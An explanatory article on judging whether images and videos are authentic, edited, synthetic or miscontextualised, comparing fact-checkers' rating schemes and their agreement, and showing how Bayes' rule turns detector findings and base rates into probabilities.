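# Graded and yes-or-no answers when AI systems judge whether evidence is authentic

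## What is someone asking when they ask an AI assistant whether something is real?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accept photographs, videos and scanned documents as well as text, and many people now use them to check whether something they have seen is genuine. On the social network X, people ask in public. Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after X integrated it. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. Money can also depend on the answer. Merchants, insurers and platform moderators use photographs of dented cars and spoiled food to settle disputes, and Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, cite reports of customers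 sending in AI-altered pictures of rotten goods to get refunds.

"Is this real?" usually combines several questions that can have different answers, even though it sounds like a single yes-or-no question.

### Four questions about one photograph

Take an invented example. A photograph is going round that shows a street under brown water. The water reaches the door handles of the parked cars, and a woman is wading past a bakery. The caption reads "Mill Street, Varnley, this morning". Someone whose mother lives in Varnley passes it to an assistant and asks whether it is real. She could be asking any of these:

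1. Did a camera record this scene, or did an AI model generate it?
2. If a camera recorded it, did anyone change the picture afterwards?
3. Does the caption give the right time and place?
4. Did Mill Street flood this morning?

The daughter mostly wants an answer to the last question. An insurer who receives the same picture with a claim for the bakery's ovens may already know that the town flooded, and wants to know whether the water was as high as the photograph shows.

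After a real flood, people may share AI-generated images, genuine footage of other events, or genuine footage of the flood with a false explanation. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026) examined posts on Facebook, YouTube and X after a flash flood struck the border between Nepal and China on August 26, 2026. A before-and-after picture came from an OpenAI image generator. A clip with more than 360,000 views was a genuine recording of a 2021 mudslide in Atami, Japan, and another genuine clip came from India in 2025. One post showed the actual flood but falsely claimed that a research facility in Alaska had caused it. Floods in India and Pakistan a year earlier drew a similar mixture of unrelated and AI-generated footage, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

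Altered photographs of true events are harder to classify as real or fake. In March 2026, a sharp picture circulated of a US pilot kneeling before a local man in Kuwait after parachuting from his jet. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a Google AI watermark in the picture, and that the pilot had four fingers on each hand. Yet a video showed the same scene, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph matched the sharp one. Somebody had apparently used an AI tool to make a real photograph clearer. A picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq had a similar history, but the fire was much smaller in the original.

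### Four categories

Four terms cover most of these cases. An item is *authentic* if it records the scene it shows, if nobody has changed it in a way that alters its meaning, and if it comes with its true time, place and event. An *edited* item is a real recording whose content someone changed afterwards, with or without AI. A *synthetic* item comes out of an AI model, and no camera recorded the scene. A *miscontextualised* item is a genuine recording that someone presents with a false time, place, event or description. Here is how the Varnley picture could fall into each:

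| What the picture is | Did a camera record it? | Did anyone change its content? | Is the caption right? | Did Mill Street flood this morning? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's photograph from this morning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Authentic |
| A photograph of Mill Street in an earlier flood | Yes | No | No, wrong date | Perhaps | Miscontextualised |
| This morning's photograph, with ankle-deep water raised to the door handles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not so deep | Edited |
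| A picture someone generated after reading about the flood | No | Does not apply | Right place and day | Yes | Synthetic |
| A picture someone generated as a hoax | No | Does not apply | No | No | Synthetic |

The last two rows share a category but differ on whether the event happened, which is what the daughter wants to know. So even a correct category is not always enough to answer her question.

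Some cases are hard to classify. A photograph is still authentic after cropping, compression or the addition of a broadcaster's logo, since none of these normally changes what it means. Sharpening is a matter of degree, and an AI tool that "sharpens" a face adds detail the camera never captured. An item can also belong in two categories, such as an edited photograph with a false date, and a useful answer then names both problems. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) also had difficulty with staged scenes and screenshots in *VeriTaS*, a collection of 25,000 claims for testing automated fact-checking. Footage of a flood staged by a film crew may be unaltered, but it doesn't show a real flood. A screenshot of a post containing a synthetic flood picture accurately records what was on the screen, but that doesn't help someone who is asking about the flood.

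A yes-or-no test has to draw a line between real and fake, and test designers draw it in different places. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks chatbots whether images that circulated online are real or fake, and its instructions count generated, edited, recreated and enhanced images as fake. A false caption doesn't make an image fake, because a genuine photograph with the wrong date contains nothing fabricated. Under those rules, the sharpened picture of the Kuwait pilot is fake and the Atami mudslide is real. The rules are sensible for testing a detector of AI images, but they would be a poor guide for someone trying to work out what had happened in Kuwait or Nepal.

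*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels an image "supported" or "refuted" according to whether the situation it shows has factual support, however the image was made. Of its 3,114 supported images, 2,073 are synthetic pictures made from reference material about real situations. A generated picture of a real flood on Mill Street could therefore pass this test and fail the one by Yu and colleagues. There is a case for each label. The daughter would correctly learn from the picture that the street flooded, but the insurer would learn nothing from it, because the model invented the waterline, the cars and the woman.

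### Three things a grade can measure

A graded answer can avoid some of this, but only if it is clear what the grades measure. A grade can describe what someone did to the item, how misleading the item is, or how sure the judge is, and these vary separately.

Yu and colleagues cite a case reported by the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, in which someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Most of the frame is untouched, so the photograph is near the genuine end of a scale of alteration. On a scale of misleadingness it is at the other end, because it was submitted to prove that the vehicles were gone. None of the 24 AI systems tested both accepted the original and rejected the edit, so a judge who saw only the edited picture would have little reason to be certain either way. The Kuwait picture is nearly the reverse, since AI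 reworked detail across the image but the scene it shows took place.

Small changes can also mislead people unintentionally. In January 2026, an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis went viral. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick write that Pretti was holding a phone, which some people who saw the enhanced frame mistook for a weapon.

If an assistant calls the Varnley picture "partly fake", the daughter can't tell whether it means that someone raised the waterline, that the street is right but the year is wrong, or that something about the reflections looks odd and the assistant is not certain. "Half true" is ambiguous in the same way, and professional fact-checkers use labels of this sort. Their labels can also be inconsistent, as two articles by the Philippine organisation VERA Files show. VERA Files' *Fact check* of a probably AI-generated picture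 of flooding in Cebu, where there really was a deep flood, calls the picture "fake". VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) of AI pictures that exaggerated a real flood in Taiwan calls them "misleading". The two cases are much alike, but "fake" describes the picture and "misleading" describes its effect on a reader.

Rothermel and colleagues deal with this by scoring separately whether an image or video is authentic, whether its context is right, whether the claim is true, and whether it leaves out something crucial. Each score runs from −1 to 1, with the middle of the scale reserved for doubt and 0 meaning there is not enough information to decide. A photograph that someone has certainly edited in one small but meaningful place scores close to −1 for authenticity, and a separate tag ("AI-generated", "manipulated" or "forged") records what was done to it.

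Percentages can cause the same confusion. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that an online tool rated a video supposedly showing a flood in Nepal as 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. That figure expresses the tool's certainty, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that AI made 97.2% of the video, or that the flood itself was almost certainly invented.

### What an assistant can go on

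An assistant has three kinds of evidence to work with, and they bear on different questions.

An item's appearance mostly helps show whether a camera recorded it and whether anyone changed it. The pilot's missing fingers are one example of such evidence. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* lists similar glitches in a generated video, in which red containers and motorbikes suddenly appear and disappear and people seem to walk towards the wave. Appearance is a weak guide to dates, because an old photograph of Mill Street under water has no visual flaw.

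Watermarks and provenance records give evidence of how a file was made. A watermark is a hidden signal that an image generator embeds in its output for a matching detector to find. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI also uses, appears in most of the cases above. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that states how someone made and changed it, usually in a format called C2PA. OpenAI explains that the record can carry more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the company's checking tool gives no definitive conclusion when it finds neither, since both can go missing. A positive result also has limits. In November 2025, AFP found Google watermarks in a picture that Thai border police had posted of flood rescuers with automatic weapons. Khaleej Times' *Fact check* (2025) reports that the police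 had used AI to add the guns and body armour to a real photograph of unarmed officers in life vests doing flood relief. The watermark alone could not have shown whether the picture was an altered photograph or entirely invented.

The third source is a search for an earlier copy of the picture or for reports of the event, and it is the main way to check a caption. Ordinary reverse image search turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches, while chatbots have tended to describe the picture in words and search for those words. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that most of the seven chatbots did this when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested them on ten press photographs in 2025. One photograph showed the floods in Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings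 and the muddy water to identify the correct city, date and photographer. It got none of the other nine photographs completely right. Grok picked up many of the same clues in the Valencia photograph but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice.

It is easy to read too much into a search that finds nothing. GPT-5 judged a Reuters photograph from Gaza to be AI-generated partly because it had found no copy in the press. A genuine picture taken on Mill Street an hour ago would have no copy in the press either.

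Still, searching can help an assistant support its verdict. Wang and colleagues tested models with and without search and source-reading tools. With the tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its scores on supported and refuted images) rose only from 75.87% to 78.13%, but the share of images for which it gave both the right verdict and sufficient grounds rose from 3.67% to 50.49%. Without them, it was often right but could rarely give the daughter a reason she could check.

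### The forms an answer can take

Suppose the assistant searches and finds a small, blurred newspaper picture of a 2019 flood in Varnley, apparently taken from the same spot. The assistant could report back in five ways.

- **Yes or no:** "No, this photograph is not real."
- **A category:** "This is a genuine photograph with a false date: it shows Mill Street in the 2019 flood."
- **A probability:** "There is about an 80% chance that this photograph dates from the 2019 flood."
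- **Unsure:** "I can't tell whether this photograph is from this morning."
- **A combination:** "This is most likely a genuine photograph from the 2019 flood (about 80%), though it could be from this morning (15%) or edited or synthetic (5%), and I have not yet checked whether Varnley is flooding today."

All of these are in use in some form. Yu and colleagues ask for a two-way verdict with a short reason. Tan and colleagues showed people genuine and synthetic evidence photographs and recorded both their decisions and their confidence, which is a simple combination. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test often used "likely" or "appears to be", which amounts to a probability without the number, and sometimes declined to answer.

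A probability needs to refer to a specific claim. "80% real" would be no more useful to the daughter than "partly fake", but she could use an 80% probability that the date is 2019. "Unsure" is also different from 50%, because an assistant that has looked at nothing and one that has found strong evidence on both sides might each say fifty-fifty. The flat "no" is correct about the caption but wrong about whether the image came from a camera. If she takes it to mean that Varnley isn't flooded, she may not ring her mother.

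## Which categories do fact-checkers use, and do they agree on them?

Professional fact-checkers were sorting misleading pictures and videos years before AI assistants were, and many stopped using the word "fake" early on. In February 2017 First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists in verification, published seven categories of false and misleading content, partly to discourage the phrase "fake news". Much of the material in circulation was genuine but presented out of context, so the phrase didn't describe it. The schemes that followed overlap considerably, but the same label can mean different things in different schemes, and some mix up what someone did to a picture with how badly the picture misleads.

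### Labels for what someone did

The Washington Post's 2019 guide to manipulated video has three categories, each with two types. "Missing context" covers misrepresentation (genuine footage with a false description) and isolation (a short clip that hides the larger scene). "Deceptive editing" covers omission (cutting out an important part) and splicing (joining separate pieces of footage). "Malicious transformation" covers doctoring (changing the pictures or sound) and fabrication (which includes deepfakes). Glenn Kessler, who edited the newspaper's Fact Checker column, described the work in First Draft's *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*. His team spent five or six months on the guide and wanted labels that people would grasp instantly, but did not test them on an audience.

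The guide became the starting point for MediaReview, a set of machine-readable tags that fact-checkers can attach to a published verdict so that databases and search engines can collect it. According to Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview*, the Lab worked with Facebook, Google, the Post and others for two years to extend the guide to still images. The vocabulary now has six codes, and *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, the definition page from the web standards project schema.org, explains them for images roughly as follows:

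- **Original:** there is no evidence that anyone misleadingly altered the image, though it may still contain a false claim.
- **Edited or cropped:** someone shows part of a larger image in order to mislead.
- **Transformed:** someone added or removed visual elements to change the meaning, intending to mislead.
- **Decontextualised:** the image is unaltered, but someone presents it inaccurately, for instance with the wrong date or place.
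- **Staged:** someone used actors or a similar contrivance, such as a screenshot of a fake tweet.
- **Satire or parody:** someone made the image as commentary and presents it as commentary.

Most of the codes can be combined. For example, the 2019 photograph of Mill Street is both original and decontextualised. An early draft of the list, reported by Nieman Lab (2020), used "authentic" instead of "original". The change was sensible, since a reader who sees "authentic" on a picture with a false date might assume the date is correct too.

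The codes fit AI images less well. The video definition counts deepfakes as a kind of transformation, and the audio definition mentions synthetic voices, but the image definition covers only adding or deleting elements. "Transformed" is still the nearest code for a flood picture made entirely by an image generator, even though there was no earlier version to change. A fact-checker would therefore have to use the same code for an invented street and for a real street with the water raised. "Original" depends on a lack of evidence of manipulation, so a good synthetic image could receive that code until someone found a flaw. Adoption has also been modest. In May 2026, Google's index showed the vocabulary on fewer than 1,000 web domains, according to the *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration* usage figures.

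### Labels for how misleading something is

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, grades statements on its six-point Truth-O-Meter. A *True* statement is accurate and leaves out nothing significant, and a *Mostly True* one needs clarification. A *Half True* statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. A *Mostly False* statement contains some truth but ignores facts that would give a different impression. Below that come *False* and *Pants on Fire*, which is for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. None of the grades describes whether or how a picture was altered, so the scale rates only the statement that somebody makes with a photograph.

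First Draft's seven types try to do both jobs. Claire Wardle, who led the organisation's research, sets them out in First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*:

1. Satire or parody, which can fool people once it loses its original setting.
2. False connection, such as a headline that the article doesn't support.
3. Misleading content, such as a selective quotation or statistic.
4. False context, which is genuine material in a false setting.
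5. Imposter content, which borrows a known logo or name.
6. Manipulated content, which is genuine material that someone altered.
7. Fabricated content, which is entirely false.

Wardle describes her categories as a spectrum with satire at one end, and Northeastern University Library's *What is "Fake News"* presents them as a ranking from least to most harmful. Wardle's own examples don't support that ranking. A Comedy Central video of a pig rescuing a goat from a pond did little damage, but it counts as fabricated because the programme's makers built an underwater track and used divers to guide the pig. A genuine photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim of the 2017 Westminster Bridge attack counts only as false context, but a Russian disinformation account used it to suggest that she didn't care. She was traumatised and on the phone to someone close to her.

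Wardle also admits that she struggled to define the third category, "misleading", when an engineer at a technology company asked her to, because the answer depends on how much of a quotation is missing or how much cropping an image changes its meaning.

Meta's fact-checking partners choose from six ratings, which are defined in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains how each rating affects a post. Posts rated *False* or *Altered* lose most of their distribution, and those rated *Partly False* lose less. For *Missing Context*, Meta mainly shows people more information. Posts rated *Satire* or *True* carry no warning label. The ratings therefore reflect both the type of problem, as with *False* and *Altered*, and its seriousness, as with *False* and *Partly False*.

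MediaReview and Meta define "missing context" differently. In MediaReview, it is the label for an unaltered photograph with the wrong date. Under Meta's rules, that photograph is *False* because it is authentic material offered as proof of an unrelated event, and *Missing Context* is for material that implies a false claim without stating it. A system trained on both sets of labels without reconciling them would treat one kind of error as two.

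The table applies the definitions to three versions of the Varnley picture.

| Scheme | What the labels describe | A 2019 flood photograph with today's date | Today's photograph with the water raised | A synthetic picture of a flood that did happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post guide (video) | What someone did | Missing context | Malicious transformation | Malicious transformation |
| MediaReview | What someone did, sometimes with what they intended | Decontextualised, and also original | Transformed | Transformed, for want of a closer code |
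| First Draft's seven types | Both | False context | Manipulated | Fabricated |
| Meta | Both | False | Altered | Unclear |
| PolitiFact | How accurate the statement is | False | Depends on what the caption claims about depth | True, if the caption claims only that the street flooded |

The case in the last column is the hardest to classify. Meta's *Altered* rating is for edited or synthetic media that could mislead people about something with "no basis in fact", but this flood really happened. Meta also exempts adjustments for clarity or quality, which might let through the sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait. First Draft calls fabricated content "100 per cent false", which doesn't fit a picture of a real flood either. All of these schemes date from a time when few people could make a convincing fake photograph of a real event.

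Meta's ratings may not last. The company said in April 2025 that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is now testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, where they may also replace fact-checking. Meta's oversight board considers the notes insufficient on their own and wants the company to keep fact-checking alongside them.

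### How common is each kind?

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), by Google researchers and several fact-checking organisations, is the largest count. Its 83 trained raters in India and the United States reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, finishing in November 2023. They took each fact check's conclusions as true and recorded what type of media the claim relied on and what was wrong with it. About 80% of recent claims relied on a picture, video or recording. Video had overtaken still images by 2022, but the detailed categories cover only images.

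Dufour and colleagues sorted the images into context manipulations (a false statement about what the image shows or where it came from), content manipulations (altered or synthetic images) and images that merely carry a false claim as text. Context manipulations were the most common at every point with enough data, and content manipulations were the least common. This order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no change to the image.

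AI images were a very small share of content manipulations until early 2023. They then rose quickly, and by the end of the count they were nearly as common as ordinary retouching or altered signs and lettering. Content manipulations as a whole still did not become more common than false context.

It is unknown whether false context still outnumbers AI generation. Dufour and colleagues warn that the ranking may have changed since their count ended. Their explanation for it has weakened, because anyone can now generate a flood picture almost as easily as write a false caption for an old one. But when AI images arrived in 2023, they added to the older tricks without displacing them, and the posts after the Nepal flood in August 2026 included both. Settling the question would require counting fact checks from 2024 onwards using the same categories.

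Such a count would need to allow for what catches fact-checkers' attention. In early 2023, when a synthetic picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, many organisations checked the same few AI images. *AMMeBa* counts each image once because a tally of published articles would have made AI images look more common than they were. The dataset also leaves out fact checks that did not find the claim false or misleading, so it can show what share of misleading images falls into each category, but not how likely an image is to be misleading.

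About 40% of the context manipulations in the study did not fit the main subtypes of false date, place, identity or circumstance; some credited an image to the wrong creator. In most context manipulations, the false text was part of the image, so a person who uploads only the picture to an AI assistant may upload the false caption with it. Fake official documents, such as invented vaccine exemption cards, were common enough that the researchers added a category for them partway through the study, and their share appeared to be growing.

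### Do two fact-checkers give the same grade?

Nearly all the research on agreement concerns written or spoken claims rather than pictures. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two fact-checkers would match on 30% of statements by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they match on about 66%.

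The political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and put their agreement at 0.52, which she considered much too low by the standards of social science. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), a post on an economics blog, quotes the figure from her working paper. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both organisations, so the comparison rests on a small and possibly unusual set. The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), found that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the ambiguous range around *Half True* and *Mostly False*.

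Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, made a much larger comparison, using 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and 2022. Of the 749 claims that both had checked, they found only one with conflicting verdicts, after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings. Because of that adjustment, a *False* from one organisation and a *Mostly False* from the other can count as a match in their comparison but a disagreement in Lim's. The subject matter may also have made agreement more likely, if the claims that both organisations checked were mostly well-known rumours that were plainly untrue.

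*Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found both patterns in fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump. The Washington Post had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The two outlets agreed almost completely on the basic verdict and moderately on how deceptive a statement was. This makes it easier to believe both of the other two results, that fact-checkers seldom contradict each other on whether a claim is false and that they often differ by a step on the scale.

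An experiment with members of the public gives a closer look at what happens as the number of steps changes. Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnitude of Truth*, used 120 statements that PolitiFact had graded, 20 from each of its six levels. Ten paid workers judged each statement after searching for evidence. One set of workers used the six-point scale and another could give any positive number they liked, a method from psychology known as magnitude estimation. The researchers then checked how often the workers matched PolitiFact when they kept all six grades, merged neighbouring grades into three, or split the scale in half. These are the results for the six-point scale:

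| Number of grades | Random guessing | One worker | Ten workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 17% | 29% | 37% |
| Three | 33% | 51% | 60% |
| Two | 50% | 65% | 83% |

The workers' combined judgments were more accurate when there were fewer grades, only partly because a guess is then more likely to be right. Their accuracy was about 24% of the way from guessing to perfect with six grades, 40% with three, and 66% with two.

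The workers agreed with each other even less than with PolitiFact. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles many raters and accounts for how far apart their grades are, was 0.29 on the six-point scale and 0.15 when workers could choose their own numbers. More freedom therefore made individuals less consistent, but combining ten judgements largely removed the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Neither method reliably separated *Pants on Fire*, *False* and *Mostly False*.

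Graded answers did better in the same data at ranking statements. When the researchers took pairs of statements with different PolitiFact grades, the combined six-point judgements put them in the right order 81% of the time. People could often tell which statement was more accurate even though they missed the exact grade for both. Soprano and colleagues suggest a different set of three grades, which merges the grades on the false side, merges those on the true side, and leaves *Half True* alone in the middle.

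### Do fine grades give false precision?

Some critics object to fact-checking itself. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers treat political disputes as though unambiguous facts could settle them, when often they can't. Economists may reasonably disagree about a causal claim, such as that a tax cut created jobs, and a prediction about next year's deficit can't be checked yet. A single sentence can also contain several claims, and its grade then depends on how the fact-checker separates them. On this view, choosing between *Half True* and *Mostly False* makes a contestable judgement look like a measurement. Uscinski and Butler were just as critical of how fact-checkers choose which statements to check.

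Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that their evidence was thin and that they had generalised too far from awkward cases. She pointed out that separate organisations had judged the same political advertisements consistently. Uscinski answered that consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers who share sources and assumptions could all make the same mistake. He is right, and his objection applies equally to the near-perfect agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact. But consistency is still some evidence that the verdicts are more than opinion, because otherwise organisations working separately would contradict each other more than once in 749 claims.

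Fact-checkers have debated ratings too. After Lim's working paper came out, Poynter (2017) conceded that a rating is an editorial judgement and that editors' standards may shift over the years. Bill Adair, who devised the Truth-O-Meter, accepted that "ratings aren't perfect" but defended them overall. Tom Phillips, then editor of the British organisation Full Fact, complained in *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news* about a "mixture" rating that Facebook used at the time. His team kept finding posts that listed genuine vaccine side effects without saying how rare they were. "True" would have misled readers, and "mixture" did not describe the problem. Phillips wanted more ratings, whereas the agreement figures would suggest using fewer. He wanted the ratings to name different faults rather than add finer steps to a single scale.

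The objection is weaker for narrower questions about a photograph, such as whether a camera recorded the scene and on what date. These are not matters of political opinion, even when the answers are hard to find. The objection is stronger when a category depends on intention or on how much a change matters. MediaReview's "transformed" category, for example, requires an intention to mislead, and the person who sharpened the pilot's photograph may not have intended to mislead anyone.

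### Distinctions that raters can make

*AMMeBa* reports no agreement figure of this kind, although more than one rater labelled most of the single images. The raters needed several rounds of trial labelling to reach a consensus on even the first question, whether a claim depended on its picture. High agreement on the other questions would have been hard to interpret, because the raters were copying the fact-checker's conclusion rather than investigating the image themselves.

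The studies of text claims support separating broadly true claims from broadly false ones, and perhaps adding a middle grade. They give little support for finer distinctions, at least when one person is judging. For pictures, the most dependable distinctions are probably those that a document can prove. An earlier copy can prove that a date is false, and a version without the added sharks or soldiers can prove an edit. *AMMeBa*'s fact checks often included such a copy, though less often in 2023, when AI images with no original became common. No comparable document can show whether a crop is "misleading" or whether a joke has stopped being satire.

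In the Varnley case, two fact-checkers who both had the 2019 newspaper picture ought to agree that the caption gives the wrong date. If Mill Street had flooded again this morning, they could easily disagree about whether to rate the post *False* or *Mostly False*.

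## How does evidence become a probability that an item is authentic?

An assistant that says there is an 80% chance the picture shows the 2019 flood has to combine how common misdated flood pictures are in general with how strongly the old newspaper picture suggests that this one is misdated. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. It also shows how much a remark such as "I see no signs of AI" should change the probability, which can be very little.

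### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts before anyone examines the item, with the *base rate*, which is the share of fakes among items of the same kind. That share depends heavily on which items count as the same kind. Photographs attached to refund claims may include far more fakes than photographs that neighbours post in a town's Facebook group, and often nobody has measured the rate for either group.

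The strength of a finding is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an image generator garbles the shop signs in 30% of its street scenes, while blur makes the signs look garbled in 3% of genuine photographs. A garbled sign then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a synthetic picture.

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 1% is 1 to 99. The rule is:

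odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If one street scene in five is synthetic, the odds that a given scene is synthetic start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. The garbled sign raises them to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. If one scene in a hundred is synthetic, the same sign raises the probability to 9%.

### What "I see no signs of AI" is worth

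Tan and colleagues tested four AI models on 200 genuine evidence photographs and 1,200 synthetic ones from six image generators. None of the models called a genuine photograph synthetic. On average, they caught 44.1% of the synthetic pictures, but only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose pictures were hardest to detect.

Suppose one of these models finds no signs of AI in a photograph. Based on the test's figures, it would give that answer for 100% of genuine photographs and 94.1% of pictures from the hardest generator. The likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine photograph is therefore 1 / 0.941, or about 1.06. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the photograph was authentic should raise that to about 51.5%.

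The answer is stronger evidence if a fake is equally likely to have come from any of the six generators. The models passed 55.9% of all the synthetic pictures, so the ratio is 1 / 0.559, or about 1.8, which raises a 50% probability that the picture is authentic to 64%. The models caught 97.6% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus, the easiest generator to detect, so if a fake could only have come from there, the same answer would raise 50% to about 98%. A fraudster can choose the generator, so the 51.5% figure is safer for an insurer to use.

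### What a positive finding is worth

When a model calls a photograph synthetic, the ratio is the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. The test had too few genuine photographs, 200, to show that the false alarm rate is zero and the ratio infinite, even though it recorded no false alarms. A model with a true false alarm rate of 1.5% would still make no mistakes on 200 genuine photographs about one time in twenty, so 1.5% is a reasonable upper limit. The four models made 800 such judgements, but about the same 200 photographs, so the limit is based on 200. With a catch rate of 44.1%, the ratio is then at least 0.441 / 0.015, or about 29.

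A ratio of 29 makes this photograph 97% likely to be synthetic if half of the photographs are synthetic, but only about 23% likely if 1% are. In the 1% case, 10,000 photographs would include 100 synthetic ones. The model would flag 44 of those and up to 149 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so only 23% of the flagged photographs (44 of 193) would be synthetic.

| Chance of a synthetic picture beforehand | After "no signs of AI", hardest generator | After "no signs of AI", all six generators | After a flag, at a ratio of 29 |
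|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 77% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 36% | 97% |

The last column gives cautious estimates, since the true false alarm rate may be well below 1.5%. Showing that a flag has a ratio of 1,000 would take about 6,800 genuine photographs with no false alarms. But the limit applies only to photographs like those in the test, which showed things such as dented cars and spoiled food, and GPT-5 did raise a false alarm over the Reuters photograph from Gaza. The ratio also falls to about 4 if the suspected fake would have come from the generator that was hardest to detect, because the models caught so few of its pictures.

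A common mistake is to read "29 times more probable if the picture is synthetic" as "29 to 1 that the picture is synthetic". Lawyers and statisticians call this the *prosecutor's fallacy*. It leaves out the base rate, so it gives 97% in every row of the table.

### Why a detector's "99%" is a score

In December 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* reported that one online detector rated the picture 99.5% likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content, and a second gave 99%. Each percentage is a program's output and can be treated as a probability about this picture only under certain conditions.

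A detector's score has to be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) gives the usual definition: 90% of items that score 0.9 should turn out to be fake. Calibration depends partly on the base rate, the share of items that are fake. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on a collection in which half the pictures are synthetic. The prior odds that a picture is synthetic are 1 to 1, so a score of 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In a news feed where 1% of pictures are synthetic, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same score means a probability of 50%.

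Calibration also has to fit the kind of item. Biswas tested face-swap detectors on fakes from many generators, some of them unfamiliar. With labelled examples from a new generator, he could correct the scores until the average gap between stated and actual rates was between 0.008 and 0.06, even where the detector barely told real from fake. Without such examples, which nobody has when a generator first appears, he had to reuse a correction fitted to familiar images. That correction failed most on the generators that the detector was worst at recognising, with a correlation of −0.98 between the detector's skill and the size of the error.

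*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) found that scores can differ significantly between copies of the same image. This may have affected the Lead Stories result, which came from a screenshot. The paper proposes adjusting each score for image quality, so that less reliable scores count for less.

A raw score can be turned into a likelihood ratio with enough known examples. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, did this for synthetic speech. They ran their detectors on known genuine and known fake recordings, and fitted a curve to the scores of each group. The height of the fake curve at a new recording's score, divided by the height of the genuine curve, is the likelihood ratio. If both curves are bell-shaped with the same spread, there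 is a simple formula:

natural log of the ratio = (average fake score − average genuine score) / spread² × (new score − midpoint of the two averages)

Suppose fakes score 4 on average and genuine recordings score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. A new score of 2.5, halfway between the averages, gives a ratio of 1, which favors neither possibility. A score of 4 gives a ratio of about 7 in favor of a fake, and a score of 5.5 gives about 55. The method works only if the known recordings resemble the new one, as Negroni and colleagues warn.

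Lead Stories did not have to rely on the detectors because it also found the original photograph, which The New York Times had published in June 2025. The original showed Trump walking alone, so the picture was apparently an edited photograph and not a wholly invented scene, which neither percentage could have shown.

### More than two categories

The same method works for several categories if they don't overlap. Each category's new probability is its starting probability times the probability of the finding if that category is the right one, divided by the sum of these products for all the categories.

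Take the newspaper picture of the 2019 flood again. The daughter recognises the bakery, so a photograph of another town is out of the question. All the figures here are invented:

| Category | Before the search | Chance of finding such a newspaper picture | Product | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic, from this morning | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 15% |
| Miscontextualised, from 2019 | 20% | 80% | 16.0% | 80% |
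| Edited | 8% | 5% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Synthetic | 12% | 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.0% | 100% |

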